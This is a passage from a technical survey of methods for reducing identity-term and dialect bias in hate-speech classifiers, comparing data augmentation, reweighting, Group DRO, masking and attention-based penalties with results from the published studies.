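For each over-represented identity term, Dixon and colleagues added harmless text until the toxic share of texts with that term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths because toxic comments tend to be short, and adding only long harmless texts might have taught the network only that long texts with "gay" are harmless. The dataset lacked harmless comments with these terms, so they took passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed that these were harmless. Raters checked 1,000 of the passages and judged 99.5% of them harmless.

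They added 4,620 passages to 127,820 comments, and most of the added passages probably contained the word "gay". The training set had an estimated 400 toxic comments with that word, and reducing their share to 9.6% of all texts containing it would require nearly 3,500 more harmless texts.

Any extra text might have helped, so a control model got 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles instead. The table gives averages over ten training runs. The template sentences, such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything", are synthetic, and half are toxic.

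| Training data | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, template sentences | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 | 36.73 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| With balancing passages | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 | 30.73 |

The random passages made everything slightly worse, so the improvement came from the balancing. Differences between rates for about 50 terms cannot add up to 74, so these figures probably sum the ten runs, and Zhang and colleagues quote them at a tenth of the size. If so, a term's FPR differed from the overall rate by an average of 15 percentage points before balancing and 11 afterwards, so most of the bias remained.

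AUC on ordinary comments fell by only 0.001, but a larger problem would hardly show up in this test, because only about 160 of its 31,866 comments contain "gay". The false negative equality difference measures how much the false negative rate varies between terms, so it would not rise if the classifier missed more abuse about every group equally.

### Swapped copies

Counterfactual augmentation adds training data without collecting new text. Developers copy training examples, swap the identity words, and give each copy the label of the original. For example, if a tweet that insults women is labeled "sexist", the copy that insults men gets the same label. Once every example has its counterpart, the swapped words no longer predict the label.

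Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, used a set of 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist. Other researchers had collected the tweets by searching for terms common in sexist posts, and a classifier trained on them labeled "You are a good woman" as sexist. Park and colleagues swapped male and female words in the training tweets, then tested three kinds of neural network on 576 pairs of template sentences. Across the three networks, the false positive equality difference fell from 0.25–0.31 to 0.04–0.10, and AUC on the original test tweets fell by about 0.01.

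Combining swapping with debiased word embeddings (word vectors with gender associations removed) produced the most equal error rates. In one network, the false negative difference fell from 0.301 to 0.006 and the false positive difference from 0.254 to 0.027, while AUC on the original test set fell from 0.887 to 0.873. But AUC on the template sentences was only 0.667, so the network was poor at recognizing abuse of either men or women, even though it treated them almost equally.

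Better data helped more with that problem. Park and colleagues found little gender bias in uncorrected classifiers trained on the Founta tweets, with a false positive difference of at most 0.045. When they trained a network first on those tweets, then on the sexism tweets with swapping and debiased embeddings, AUC on the templates rose from 0.631 to 0.912. AUC on the original test set fell from 0.890 to 0.855, the largest loss they recorded for that network. They point out that this test set has the same bias as the training set, so a classifier that stops relying on gendered words loses cues that help it there.

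Swapping goes wrong when the new word changes the sentence's meaning, as in Zhang and colleagues' example "He gives birth." If "That's so straight" is copied from an insult and keeps its toxic label, it teaches the classifier that a harmless phrase is abusive. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) proposes filtering swaps by how likely the sentence is with each group's name in it. The filter discards swaps that drastically alter the meaning and keeps those between groups that could plausibly appear in the same sentence. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that unrealistic copies also lower accuracy by adding noise. The list of groups must also suit the country. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* treats some groups on existing lists, such as Sikhs, as irrelevant to hate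 speech in Dutch society.

Even sensible swaps produce many near-duplicates. In an experiment on gender bias, *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) found that plain swapping cut the accuracy gap between male and female examples from 7.2 to 0.7 percentage points but lowered overall accuracy from 96.7% to 95.6%. Varied paraphrases written by a language model left a larger gap of 1.9 points but raised overall accuracy above the original 96.7%.

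Another technique with a similar name changes the label as well as the text. Annotators make the smallest edit that turns a hateful post into a harmless one, or the reverse, so that the classifier can learn what makes a post hateful. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on a mixture of original and edited posts. On real posts with identity terms, FNR fell from 44% to 24%, but FPR rose from 36% to 43%. They attribute the rise to the many edits that replace the identity word itself. The two versions then differ only in that word, so the classifier learns that the word decides the label. FPR fell from 24% to 8% on the HateCheck test sentences, but it rose in all the other comparisons between models trained with and without the edits. Mixing edits to identity words with edits elsewhere, such as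 an added "not", produced fewer false positives.

### Weights that undo a biased selection

Zhang and colleagues keep the training text as it is and give each example a weight in the loss. They imagine a fair world in which toxicity has nothing to do with identity, and treat the dataset as a biased sample from it. Let x be the text, y its label and z the identity it mentions. Q stands for probabilities in the fair world and P for probabilities in the dataset, and S = 1 means that a comment entered the dataset. They make four assumptions:

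1. The dataset is the selected part of the fair world: P(x, y, z) = Q(x, y, z | S = 1).
2. In the fair world, identity does not predict the label: Q(y | z) = Q(y).
3. Selection depends only on the label and the identity, not on anything else in the text, and every combination has some chance of selection: Q(S = 1 | x, y, z) = Q(S = 1 | y, z) > 0.
4. Selection does not change how often each identity appears: P(z) = Q(z), so Q(S = 1 | z) = Q(S = 1).

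By the first assumption and Bayes' rule, the toxic share that one observes for an identity is

P(y | z) = Q(S = 1 | y, z) Q(y | z) / Q(S = 1 | z)

The second assumption turns Q(y | z) into Q(y), and the fourth turns the denominator into Q(S = 1). Rearranging gives the weight w:

w = Q(y) / P(y | z) = Q(S = 1) / Q(S = 1 | y, z)

The right-hand side is the average chance of selection divided by the chance for comments with this label and identity. A kind of comment that is twice as likely as average to enter the dataset therefore counts half. By the third assumption the same ratio equals Q(x, y, z) / P(x, y, z), and multiplying the loss by it replaces one distribution with the other:

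Σ P(x, y, z) · w · loss = Σ Q(x, y, z) · loss

Training on the weighted dataset therefore amounts to training on data from the fair world. Nobody can observe Q(y), the toxic share in that world, so Zhang and colleagues suggest using the dataset's own share, P(y), which gives w = P(y) / P(y | z).

In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, 14% of all comments are toxic, compared with 30% of the identity set and 10% of the background. A toxic identity comment therefore gets a weight of 0.14 / 0.30 = 0.47. The table also shows a simpler scheme that weights the comments in each of the four groups in inverse proportion to the group's size.

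| | Comments | Selection weight | Weighted total | Inverse-size weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, toxic | 60 | 0.47 | 28 | 4.17 | 250 |
| Identity, harmless | 140 | 1.23 | 172 | 1.79 | 250 |
| Background, toxic | 80 | 1.40 | 112 | 3.13 | 250 |
| Background, harmless | 720 | 0.96 | 688 | 0.35 | 250 |

With selection weights, 14% of each set is toxic, so the identity no longer predicts the label. The overall toxic share and the size of each set stay the same.

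Reweighting has a similar effect to setting separate thresholds. If a classifier fits the weighted data perfectly, it multiplies the original odds that an identity comment is toxic by 0.47 / 1.23 = 0.38. An identity comment then needs an original toxicity probability of 0.72 to score 0.5, while a background comment needs only 0.41. As with the higher threshold for identity comments in the earlier example, the classifier flags fewer harmless comments about the group but also misses more attacks on it.

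Whether that is a mistake depends on the second assumption. The weights correct an error if toxic comments about gay people are common only because of the way the data was collected. But if people on the platform do attack gay people more often, the weights prepare the classifier for conditions it will not meet in use. The third assumption is doubtful because people who collect abuse search for particular words and accounts, which favours some wordings over others.

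Zhang and colleagues also prove that when toxicity is unrelated to identity, a classifier with equalized odds also satisfies demographic parity and equal precision. This is possible because the base rate of toxicity is then the same for every identity group, which is not true of real comments.

In the experiments, a separate classifier estimated P(y | z) using only the identity terms and, in the two larger datasets, the comment's length. Its prediction for each comment came after training on other comments, so no comment's own label determined its weight. The table compares standard training, weighting and the best available way of changing the data.

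| Dataset | Method | AUC, original test | AUC, templates | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism tweets | Standard training | 0.920 | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.204 |
| | Swapped copies | 0.911 | 0.651 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| | Weights | 0.897 | 0.686 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
| Wikipedia comments | Standard training | 0.960 | 0.952 | 7.413 | 3.673 |
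| | Added harmless text | 0.959 | 0.960 | 5.294 | 3.073 |
| | Weights | 0.956 | 0.961 | 4.798 | 2.491 |
| Civil Comments | Standard training | 0.928 | 0.993 | 3.088 | 3.317 |
| | Added harmless text | 0.928 | 0.999 | 0.180 | 3.111 |
| | Weights | 0.922 | 0.999 | 0.085 | 2.538 |

The equality differences cover two genders in the first dataset and 50 identities in the others, so they are comparable only within a dataset. Weighting reduced the false positive difference about as much as changing the data did, without any new text. But it always lowered AUC on the original test more than changing the data did. Weighting lowered AUC by 0.023 on the sexism tweets and by 0.004 to 0.006 on the larger datasets. Where harmless text with the right identity terms is available, adding it seems to reduce bias with less loss of accuracy.

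On the Civil Comments templates, weighting lowered the overall FPR from 3.5% to 0.1% and the overall FNR from 6.8% to 6.1%, so the classifier did not miss more abuse there. But toxic templates such as "I hate all gay people" are easy to recognize. After weighting, the classifier is most likely to miss ambiguous comments, and for real comments Zhang and colleagues report only overall AUC, not FNR.

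### Weights by inverse group size

Many developers use the simpler weights in the table, or get the same effect by sampling equally from each group. Like selection weights, these remove the link between identity and toxicity, but they also raise the toxic share from 14% to 50%, which raises every score. The odds of toxicity are multiplied by 9 for background comments and by 2.3 for identity comments, so a background comment with an original probability of 0.10 now scores 0.5, as does an identity comment with an original probability of 0.30. The scores no longer match how often comments are toxic, and the classifier flags far more comments in both sets unless the developer raises the threshold.

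Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, show this on Civil Comments. They built a training set with 50,000 comments from each of the four groups, partly by generating paraphrases, and tested on comments in their original proportions. In their best model, a small neural network, the false positive rate rose from 3% to 11% for comments that mention an identity and from 1% to 6% for other comments. False negatives fell in both sets, and AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82.

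Reichert and colleagues conclude that bias fell, because the false positive rate for comments that mention an identity dropped from three times the rate for other comments to less than twice that rate. But the difference between the two rates grew from 2 to 5 percentage points, and harmless comments about an identity were almost four times as likely to be flagged as before. A higher classification threshold would reverse part of these increases, which makes it hard to separate the effect of balancing groups from that of adding toxic examples.

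### Group DRO and simple balancing

Inverse-size weights stay fixed, even if the classifier soon does well on a small group and badly on a large one. Group DRO, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2019, changes the weights during training. It minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimize over θ the maximum over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L_g is the average loss in group g, and the weights q_g are positive and add up to 1. The groups are usually combinations of label and identity, like the four in the table. Each training step first updates the weights and then the model:

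q_g ← q_g exp(ηL_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(ηL_h)

θ ← θ − γ Σ_g q_g ∇L_g(θ)

The constant η sets how fast the weights change, and γ sets how fast the model changes. Suppose four groups start with a weight of 25% each, harmless identity comments have a loss of 0.9 and the other groups 0.3, and η is 0.1. After one step, the weight of harmless identity comments is 26%. If the losses stayed the same, their weight would reach 87% after 50 steps. In practice, the model improves on that group, so its loss falls and weight moves to the other groups.

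The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. In the example of 1,000 comments, it is 80% for the original classifier, which raises false alarms on identity comments and misses abuse in the background. The higher threshold for identity comments lowers it to 70%, because the classifier then misses attacks on the group. Worst-group accuracy reflects both false alarms and missed abuse, but it does not show which of them caused a low score.

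Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether Group DRO is worth its complexity. They trained BERT on Civil Comments, where 16.4% of comments that mention one of eight identities were toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The simple alternatives balanced the classes or groups, either by sampling each equally often or by discarding examples until each was as small as the smallest.

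| Method | Group labels used in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 61.3% |
| Equal sampling of classes | No | 67.5% |
| Discarding to equal classes | No | 51.2% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 67.8% |
| Equal sampling of groups | Yes | 72.0% |
| Discarding to equal groups | Yes | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9% |

The three methods that used group labels did not differ significantly. Group DRO was clearly better only on a dataset of sentence pairs unrelated to toxicity. Discarding comments until the groups are equal in size would keep only 50,924 of the 269,038 training comments, yet this method worked as well as any other. It was also faster: across the four datasets in the study, an epoch took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for Group DRO.

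One reason that throwing away four fifths of the data does no harm is that weights have little effect on a network large enough to fit every training example. Once all the losses are close to zero, multiplying them by different weights changes almost nothing. Weighting therefore works only if the developer stops training early or otherwise prevents a perfect fit. When Idrissi and colleagues removed these safeguards, worst-group accuracy averaged over the datasets fell by 12 points with equal sampling of groups, 10.3 with Group DRO and 1.5 with discarding. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that when the data contain extreme values, a linear classifier trained on all the data can rely on the misleading feature, and that discarding examples until the groups are equal lowers the worst-group error.

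It is less clear what the gain on Civil Comments means for people who mention an identity. Balancing toxic and harmless comments, without regard to group, also produced more than half of the gain. That step leaves 61% of identity comments and 40% of the others toxic, so it does not remove the misleading association. The improvement may come largely from catching more abuse, which would fit the higher false positive rates that Reichert and colleagues found. The evidence on class balancing is shaky, though, because discarding comments until the classes are equal aims at the same proportions and did much worse, and results for the five best settings for equal sampling of classes ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%.

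Idrissi and colleagues report only worst-group accuracy, so their results do not show how average accuracy changed. Surana's comparison on the same dataset, however, found a lower overall AUC.

### Training without group labels

Because reliable group labels are scarce, some methods train without them. Just Train Twice uses the classifier's own mistakes instead. It trains a first model briefly, on the theory that this model will rely on easy associations and misclassify examples where those associations don't hold. It then repeats the misclassified examples many times in the training set of a second model. A harmless comment about gay people that the first model flagged would count for more in training the second. As the table shows, this recovered a good part of the gain on Civil Comments.

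Even with methods that ignore groups during training, a developer still needs some examples with reliable group labels, though far fewer than a full training set. Idrissi and colleagues used group labels in a validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training for these methods too. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

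Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness*, tested a more elaborate method of this type, LWBC, which gives more weight to examples that a committee of classifiers gets wrong. On Civil Comments, they tested it with pairs of groups that were absent from training, and its accuracy was 51% for one pair and 43% for another. This is another case where error rates were fairly similar across groups but the predictions were not useful. Chen and colleagues ran LWBC as a baseline for their own method, so a more careful set-up might do better.

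Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, applied weights without group labels to dialect bias. Instead of identity words, they looked for two-word phrases that occur mostly with one label. For phrase j and class c, the bias is the weighted share of tweets with that phrase that have that label:

b_j^c = Σ(1 + αᵢ) over tweets with phrase j and label c / Σ(1 + αᵢ) over all tweets with phrase j

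If a phrase appears in nine offensive tweets and one harmless tweet, its bias towards "offensive" is 0.9. Giving the harmless tweet nine times the weight of each of the others reduces this to 0.5. The algorithm picks a positive αᵢ for each tweet i to minimize the sum of every phrase's largest bias towards any class, plus a penalty on large weights. Training then multiplies each tweet's loss by 1 + αᵢ.

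Mozafari and colleagues trained BERT on the Davidson tweets and on a second dataset labeled for racism and sexism. They applied each classifier to 10,000 AAE-aligned and 10,000 white-aligned tweets from the Blodgett corpus. The table gives the average probability of a class for AAE-aligned tweets divided by the average for white-aligned tweets.

| Training data | Class | Ratio before weighting | Ratio after weighting |
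|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Hate | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Racism and sexism tweets | Racism | 10.6 | 3.7 |
| Racism and sexism tweets | Sexism | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The ratio of 10.6 compares two small numbers, the classifier's average racism probability of 4.9% for AAE-aligned tweets and 0.5% for white-aligned tweets. The change for "offensive" matters more, as the average probability fell from 36% to 19% for AAE-aligned tweets and from 14% to 11% for white-aligned ones. Without toxicity labels for these tweets, nobody can tell how much of this fall came from fewer false alarms and how much came from missed abuse.

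Performance fell more than it did for identity terms. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 91 to 86 on the Davidson test set and from 81 to 78 on the other. Mozafari and colleagues explain that the phrases predict the labels in the test sets as well as they do in the training sets, so a classifier that relies on them less makes more errors. They also found tweets that annotators had labelled as hate although the words were ordinary in the writer's dialect. Some of the new "errors" may therefore be correct, and later work on relabelling examines this possibility.

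### If the labels are wrong

All these weights rely on the labels being correct. The derivation by Zhang and colleagues allows for bias in which comments reach the dataset, but not in how annotators label them. Suppose instead that identity comments in the example are toxic no more often than the background, so that 20 of the 200 are toxic, but annotators have labelled another 40 as toxic because they contain a reclaimed slur, a word that members of the group use among themselves without hostility.

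The selection weights are the same as before because the recorded counts are the same. They reduce the total weight of identity comments labelled toxic from 60 to 28, but two thirds of that weight still falls on mislabelled comments. The identity itself no longer predicts toxicity, which helps harmless comments without the slur. Harmless comments with the slur don't benefit if annotators labelled every one of them toxic, because every weighted example with the slur is then labelled toxic, whatever positive weights are used, and the training data still favour flagging it. Similarly, in the method of Mozafari and colleagues, if a harmless AAE phrase always has the label "offensive", its bias is 1 for any choice of αᵢ.

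Other schemes can give such errors more weight. A wrong "toxic" label on an identity comment has a weight of 0.47 with selection weights but 4.17 with inverse-size weights. If annotators mislabelled only some of the comments with the slur, the classifier cannot predict which, so the loss in that group stays high and Group DRO keeps adding weight to it. Just Train Twice can amplify wrong labels more directly. When its first model correctly judges a mislabelled comment to be harmless, the method counts this as a mistake and repeats the comment with its wrong label, up to 100 times in the settings Idrissi and colleagues tried.

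Adding text, as Dixon and colleagues did, can change what the classifier learns about a word because it supplies new, correctly labeled examples. But the added text must use the word in the way annotators misread. Encyclopedia articles contain many harmless sentences with "gay" but very few in African American English.

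## Limiting how much a classifier relies on identity words

Rebalancing changes how often an identity word appears with each label, but the classifier can still rely on the word. Developers can instead limit that reliance directly. The crudest methods delete the word from every text or mask it by replacing it with a placeholder. More selective methods keep the word but penalize the classifier for depending on it.

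### Deleting or masking identity terms

Masking identity words turns "I am a gay man" into "I am a ___ man", which removes the word that caused the false alarm. But it also turns "I hate all gay people" into "I hate all ___ people", which could be about rude people. *SS-BERT* (Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner, 2021) lists two real comments that a BERT classifier flagged. One is the harmless statement "men and women are segregated in mosques". The other, which annotators had labelled toxic, called women's tennis "the most boring sport to watch". Without the word "women", the second comment is an opinion about tennis, while the first still mentions mosques, so a classifier can tell which religion it concerns.

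Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, measured this loss on 27,655 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They listed 25 identity words, such as "muslim" and "black", that a simple classifier relied on heavily. To measure false alarms, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing these words and assumed that none was hateful. Deleting the words from training and test texts cut the share of articles that BERT flagged from 22% to 10%. But the share of hateful Gab posts that it missed rose from 33% to 40%.

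Two other experiments found no benefit. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, masked 50 identity words in Wikipedia comments, and the average FPR on template sentences rose from 7.3% to 7.7%. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, deleted a list of identity words, slurs and swear words from the Founta tweets. The FPR for tweets that had mentioned an identity inoffensively rose from 8.4% to 18.3%. Chuang and colleagues suggest that no list can contain every biased word. That would explain why the FPR didn't fall, but not why it more than doubled.

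Panda and colleagues blame proxies, words that often occur near an identity word and can stand in for it. BERT learned language by predicting hidden words from their neighbours, so it already associates "gay" with the words around it. The templates differ only in the identity word, so masking the test sentences would have given every identity the same FPR. The rates differed widely, so Panda and colleagues must have masked only the training text. A simpler reason may therefore be that the classifier processed "gay" unmasked in the test, with whatever associations it had from pretraining.

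### Masking the proxies as well

Panda and colleagues' remedy, D-BIAS, masks the proxies together with the identity words. It finds them with normalized pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word w and an identity word a occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

nPMI(w; a) = log[p(w, a) / (p(w) p(a))] / −log p(w, a)

The result is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that always occur together. If two words each appear in 1% of comments and together in 0.5%, it is 0.74. D-BIAS (short for "Dropout BIas ASsociations") masks every word whose value with at least one identity word reaches a threshold θ. The classifier trains on the masked text with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and the developer picks the θ that gives the best accuracy on validation data.

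| Test | Method | Accuracy | Average FPR across identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | BERT | 95.9% | 7.3% |
| | Identity words masked | 95.8% | 7.7% |
| | D-BIAS | 96.6% | 1.8% |
| Wikipedia comments | BERT | 98.4% | 3.6% |
| | Identity words masked | 98.4% | 3.4% |
| | D-BIAS | 98.1% | 1.7% |

Masking random words did not help, so the choice of words matters. Plain BERT flagged every template sentence containing "gay" as toxic, and D-BIAS reduced the false positive rate for that word to about 18%. (Panda and colleagues also give 38%, but half the templates are toxic, so a rate that high is incompatible with the 83% accuracy they report for the word.) The 83% accuracy also implies that D-BIAS missed about 16% of the toxic sentences with "gay", while BERT missed almost none.

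The words that act as proxies explain much of this loss in accuracy. In the Wikipedia comments, the words most strongly associated with "gay" include "sucks", "die" and several insults, which are evidence of abuse. They also include "homophobia", a word people need when they object to abuse.

### Penalizing the importance of identity words

Kennedy and colleagues tried to avoid losing evidence by leaving the text intact and changing the loss. They first measure how much a word contributes to a prediction, using an algorithm called sampling and occlusion (SOC). For "gay" in a given sentence, a language model replaces the neighbouring words with other plausible ones, many times over. The classifier scores each variant twice, once with "gay" and once with padding in its place. The importance φ of the word w is the average difference:

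φ(w) = E[s(x) − s(x without w)]

Here s is the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate", and the average runs over the sampled neighbours. Training then adds the squared importance of every word in the text x that is on the list S:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)², for every w in both x and S

L′ is the usual cross-entropy, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If "gay" raises the score by 2 on average, the penalty at α = 0.1 is 0.4, several times the cross-entropy of 0.11 for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence. The word can still affect the score when particular words are nearby, provided its average effect is small. Plain occlusion, a variant that needs less computation, skips the sampling and measures the word's effect in its actual sentence, so it also penalizes the classifier for using "gay" in "I hate all gay people".

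The table gives results for the Gab data, averaged over ten runs. The two middle columns are approximate values calculated from the precision and recall that Kennedy and colleagues report.

| Method | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Accuracy on posts | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 33% | 9% | 85% | 22% |
| Words deleted | 40% | 9% | 84% | 10% |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 30% | 14% | 82% | 11% |
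| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 31% | 9% | 86% | 17% |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 31% | 12% | 84% | 10% |

The weak SOC penalty removed about a quarter of the false alarms on news with no visible loss of accuracy. The strong one did as well as deletion on news and missed less hate speech, but it flagged more harmless Gab posts than plain BERT did. A classifier that relies less on identity words has to rely more on other words. After the penalty, "poisoned" and "blamed" rose several hundred places in the ranking of important words, which makes sense for hate speech, but "alive", which has a less obvious connection to it, rose by more than a thousand.

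The gains are not robust. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran Kennedy and colleagues' code. On the Gab data, the weak SOC penalty again reduced the share of news articles flagged, from 30% to 25%, but deleting identity words reduced it to 16%. With classifiers trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, Kennedy and colleagues had seen the share fall from 8% to 5%. In the rerun it rose from 8% to 9%, well within the variation between runs. Zhao and colleagues tested the SOC penalty on four datasets. It barely changed F1 on three of them and lowered it from 0.768 to 0.755 on the largest, which contains 160,000 Wikipedia comments.

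### Using the identity word as a signal

Zhao and colleagues argue that a classifier needs identity words and should learn to interpret them. They noticed that among comments containing such words, the ones BERT wrongly flags as hateful tend to be factual, while the ones it correctly flags tend to be opinionated. Their model, SS-BERT, therefore adds an artificial token to each comment that holds a subjectivity score between 0 and 1 from TextBlob, a text analysis tool. BERT can attend to this token only if the comment contains a word on Kennedy and colleagues' list. The model is trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

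On about 42,000 of the Founta tweets, false positives in the test set fell from 227 to 214 and false negatives rose from 78 to 81. The false positive rate fell from 6.2% to 5.8%, and accuracy rose from 92.8% to 93.0%. The changes on the other three datasets were even smaller. One reason is that only 4% to 21% of the comments contained a listed word; "Irish", "Asian" and "Chinese" were not on the list. The subjectivity score also causes errors when someone states a prejudice as a fact. TextBlob gave "no wonder this races achieve nothing" a score of 0, and SS-BERT missed it.

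### Selecting words that predict toxicity equally in every group

Invariant rationalization, which Chuang and colleagues applied to toxicity, trains a network to choose which words the classifier may see. It involves three networks:

1. A generator selects some words of the text X and hides the rest. The selection Z is called the rationale.
2. One predictor estimates the label Y from Z alone. Its loss is Lᵢ.
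3. A second predictor also receives the environment E, which is the group that the text belongs to. Its loss is Lₑ.

If the second predictor does better, the selected words must have a different relationship to toxicity in different groups. The generator pays for this difference:

minimize Lᵢ + L_reg + λ · max(0, Lᵢ − Lₑ)

L_reg keeps the selection close to a chosen length and favours adjacent words. Suppose the generator hides every word in the earlier example of 1,000 comments, where 30% of identity comments and 10% of the background are toxic. The first predictor can then only predict 14% for every comment, with a loss of 0.405. The second predicts 30% for identity comments and 10% for the background, with a loss of 0.382. The difference of 0.023 pushes the generator to select words, such as insults, that account for the higher rate in the identity set.

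This reasoning has a gap when the words of the text determine its group, as they did here. If the generator keeps "gay", the first predictor also receives the information that the text belongs to the identity set, and the penalty disappears. The objective therefore does not guarantee that the generator will hide identity words, so support for the method has to come from its results.

Chuang and colleagues used RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on 86,000 tweets from the Founta data. They defined the groups with a word list in one version and with the Blodgett dialect detector in the other.

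| Method | F1, all tweets | FPR, inoffensive identity words | FPR, slurs | FPR, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 91.7 | 8.4% | 81.0% | 16.9% |
| Listed words deleted | 90.9 | 18.3% | 78.6% | 18.7% |
| Invariant, word groups | 91.0 | 3.4% | 76.2% | 19.6% |
| Invariant, dialect groups | 91.0 | 3.4% | 71.4% | 14.0% |

Overall F1 hardly changed, but among tweets with inoffensive identity words it fell from 90.1 to about 86. Since false positives became rarer, the classifier must have missed more abuse. The same happened to AAE tweets with the dialect version, where F1 fell from 95.9 to 93.1. The word version made dialect bias worse, as one would expect, since its word list has nothing to do with dialect.

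Some of the improvement may also come from how Chuang and colleagues chose their models. For each invariant model, they took the saved versions with an F1 score close to the best and picked the one with the lowest FPR on validation data. They do not describe doing this for plain RoBERTa. In the same comparison, Learned-Mixin, an ensemble with a deliberately biased model, did not lower the FPR for inoffensive identity words.

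### Methods that need no word list

All the methods so far rely on someone naming the relevant words or groups in advance. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, penalize reliance on any single word. In each of BERT's twelve layers, every token (a word or part of one) gets a new vector that mixes information from all the tokens in the text. The weights in this mixture are called attention. Attanasio and colleagues average them over the layer's parallel attention heads, rescale them to sum to 1, and compute the entropy for token i:

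Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ

Entropy is highest when the token draws equally on the whole text. In a text of four tokens the maximum is 1.39, and a token that gives 97% of its attention to itself has an entropy of 1.28 after the rescaling. The loss rewards high entropy, averaged over the tokens in each layer l:

L = L_C − α Σₗ Hˡ

L_C is the cross-entropy. A word like "girl" then has to take in its context before it can influence the verdict.

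Attanasio and colleagues report AUC and F1 instead of FPR and accuracy. On 5,000 English tweets labelled for misogyny, their method raised BPSN AUC on template sentences from 0.67 to 0.75 and F1 on real hateful tweets from 0.70 to 0.71. The SOC penalty raised BPSN AUC further, to 0.77, but lowered F1 to 0.60. When they removed "woman" and "women" from its list of 24 words, those figures dropped to 0.67 and 0.44. For Italian tweets, neither method helped much on the templates, where every BPSN AUC was below 0.5, the score for random guessing.

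They report an average fall of 15% in what they call the false negative rate, which is the closest figure to a false positive rate in their results. They seem to have swapped the two terms, because they describe false positives as hateful texts that the classifier labels harmless, and they attribute about 95% of the improvement to harmless texts.

Developers still use the technique, and *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package for fairness in language models, includes it. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) retested it on Civil Comments. It narrowed the gap in missed abuse between genders and between religions but widened the gap between races. The paper did find, however, that penalties on the importance of identity words can reduce bias.

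A more recent approach trains the classifier to concentrate its attention on the words that justify a label, instead of spreading it. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts in which annotators marked those words. Their loss is the cross-entropy plus α times the average of (aᵢ − rᵢ)², where aᵢ is the attention that token i receives from BERT's classification token, and rᵢ is 1 if annotators marked token i. Accuracy rose from 69.0% with plain BERT to 69.6%, and BNSP AUC rose from 0.757 to 0.835, so the classifier missed less abuse of the groups mentioned. BPSN AUC, which reflects false alarms, rose only from 0.709 to 0.718, and subgroup AUC fell from 0.762 to 0.714. The extra term applies only to posts labelled offensive or hateful, which may be why it helped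 so little with harmless ones.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) builds its list of shortcuts automatically. A language model reads 5,000 texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false. The system keeps the patterns that are statistically linked to a label. It then edits each pattern out of real texts and counts it as a shortcut if the classifier's probability for that label falls. It then retrains only the classifier's output layer, on data balanced by pattern and label.

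On Civil Comments this produced ten patterns, which covered six of the benchmark's eight identities and missed "male" and "female". BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier work reached with hand-labelled groups, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Simple word counts could not have produced the list, because the ten words most closely tied to toxicity were all insults. However, one of the system's ten patterns was derogatory language, which a toxicity classifier ought to use. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the system cannot find biases of style, because every pattern must be a simple test on the text. It therefore probably misses much of dialect bias.

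### Coded terms and reclaimed slurs

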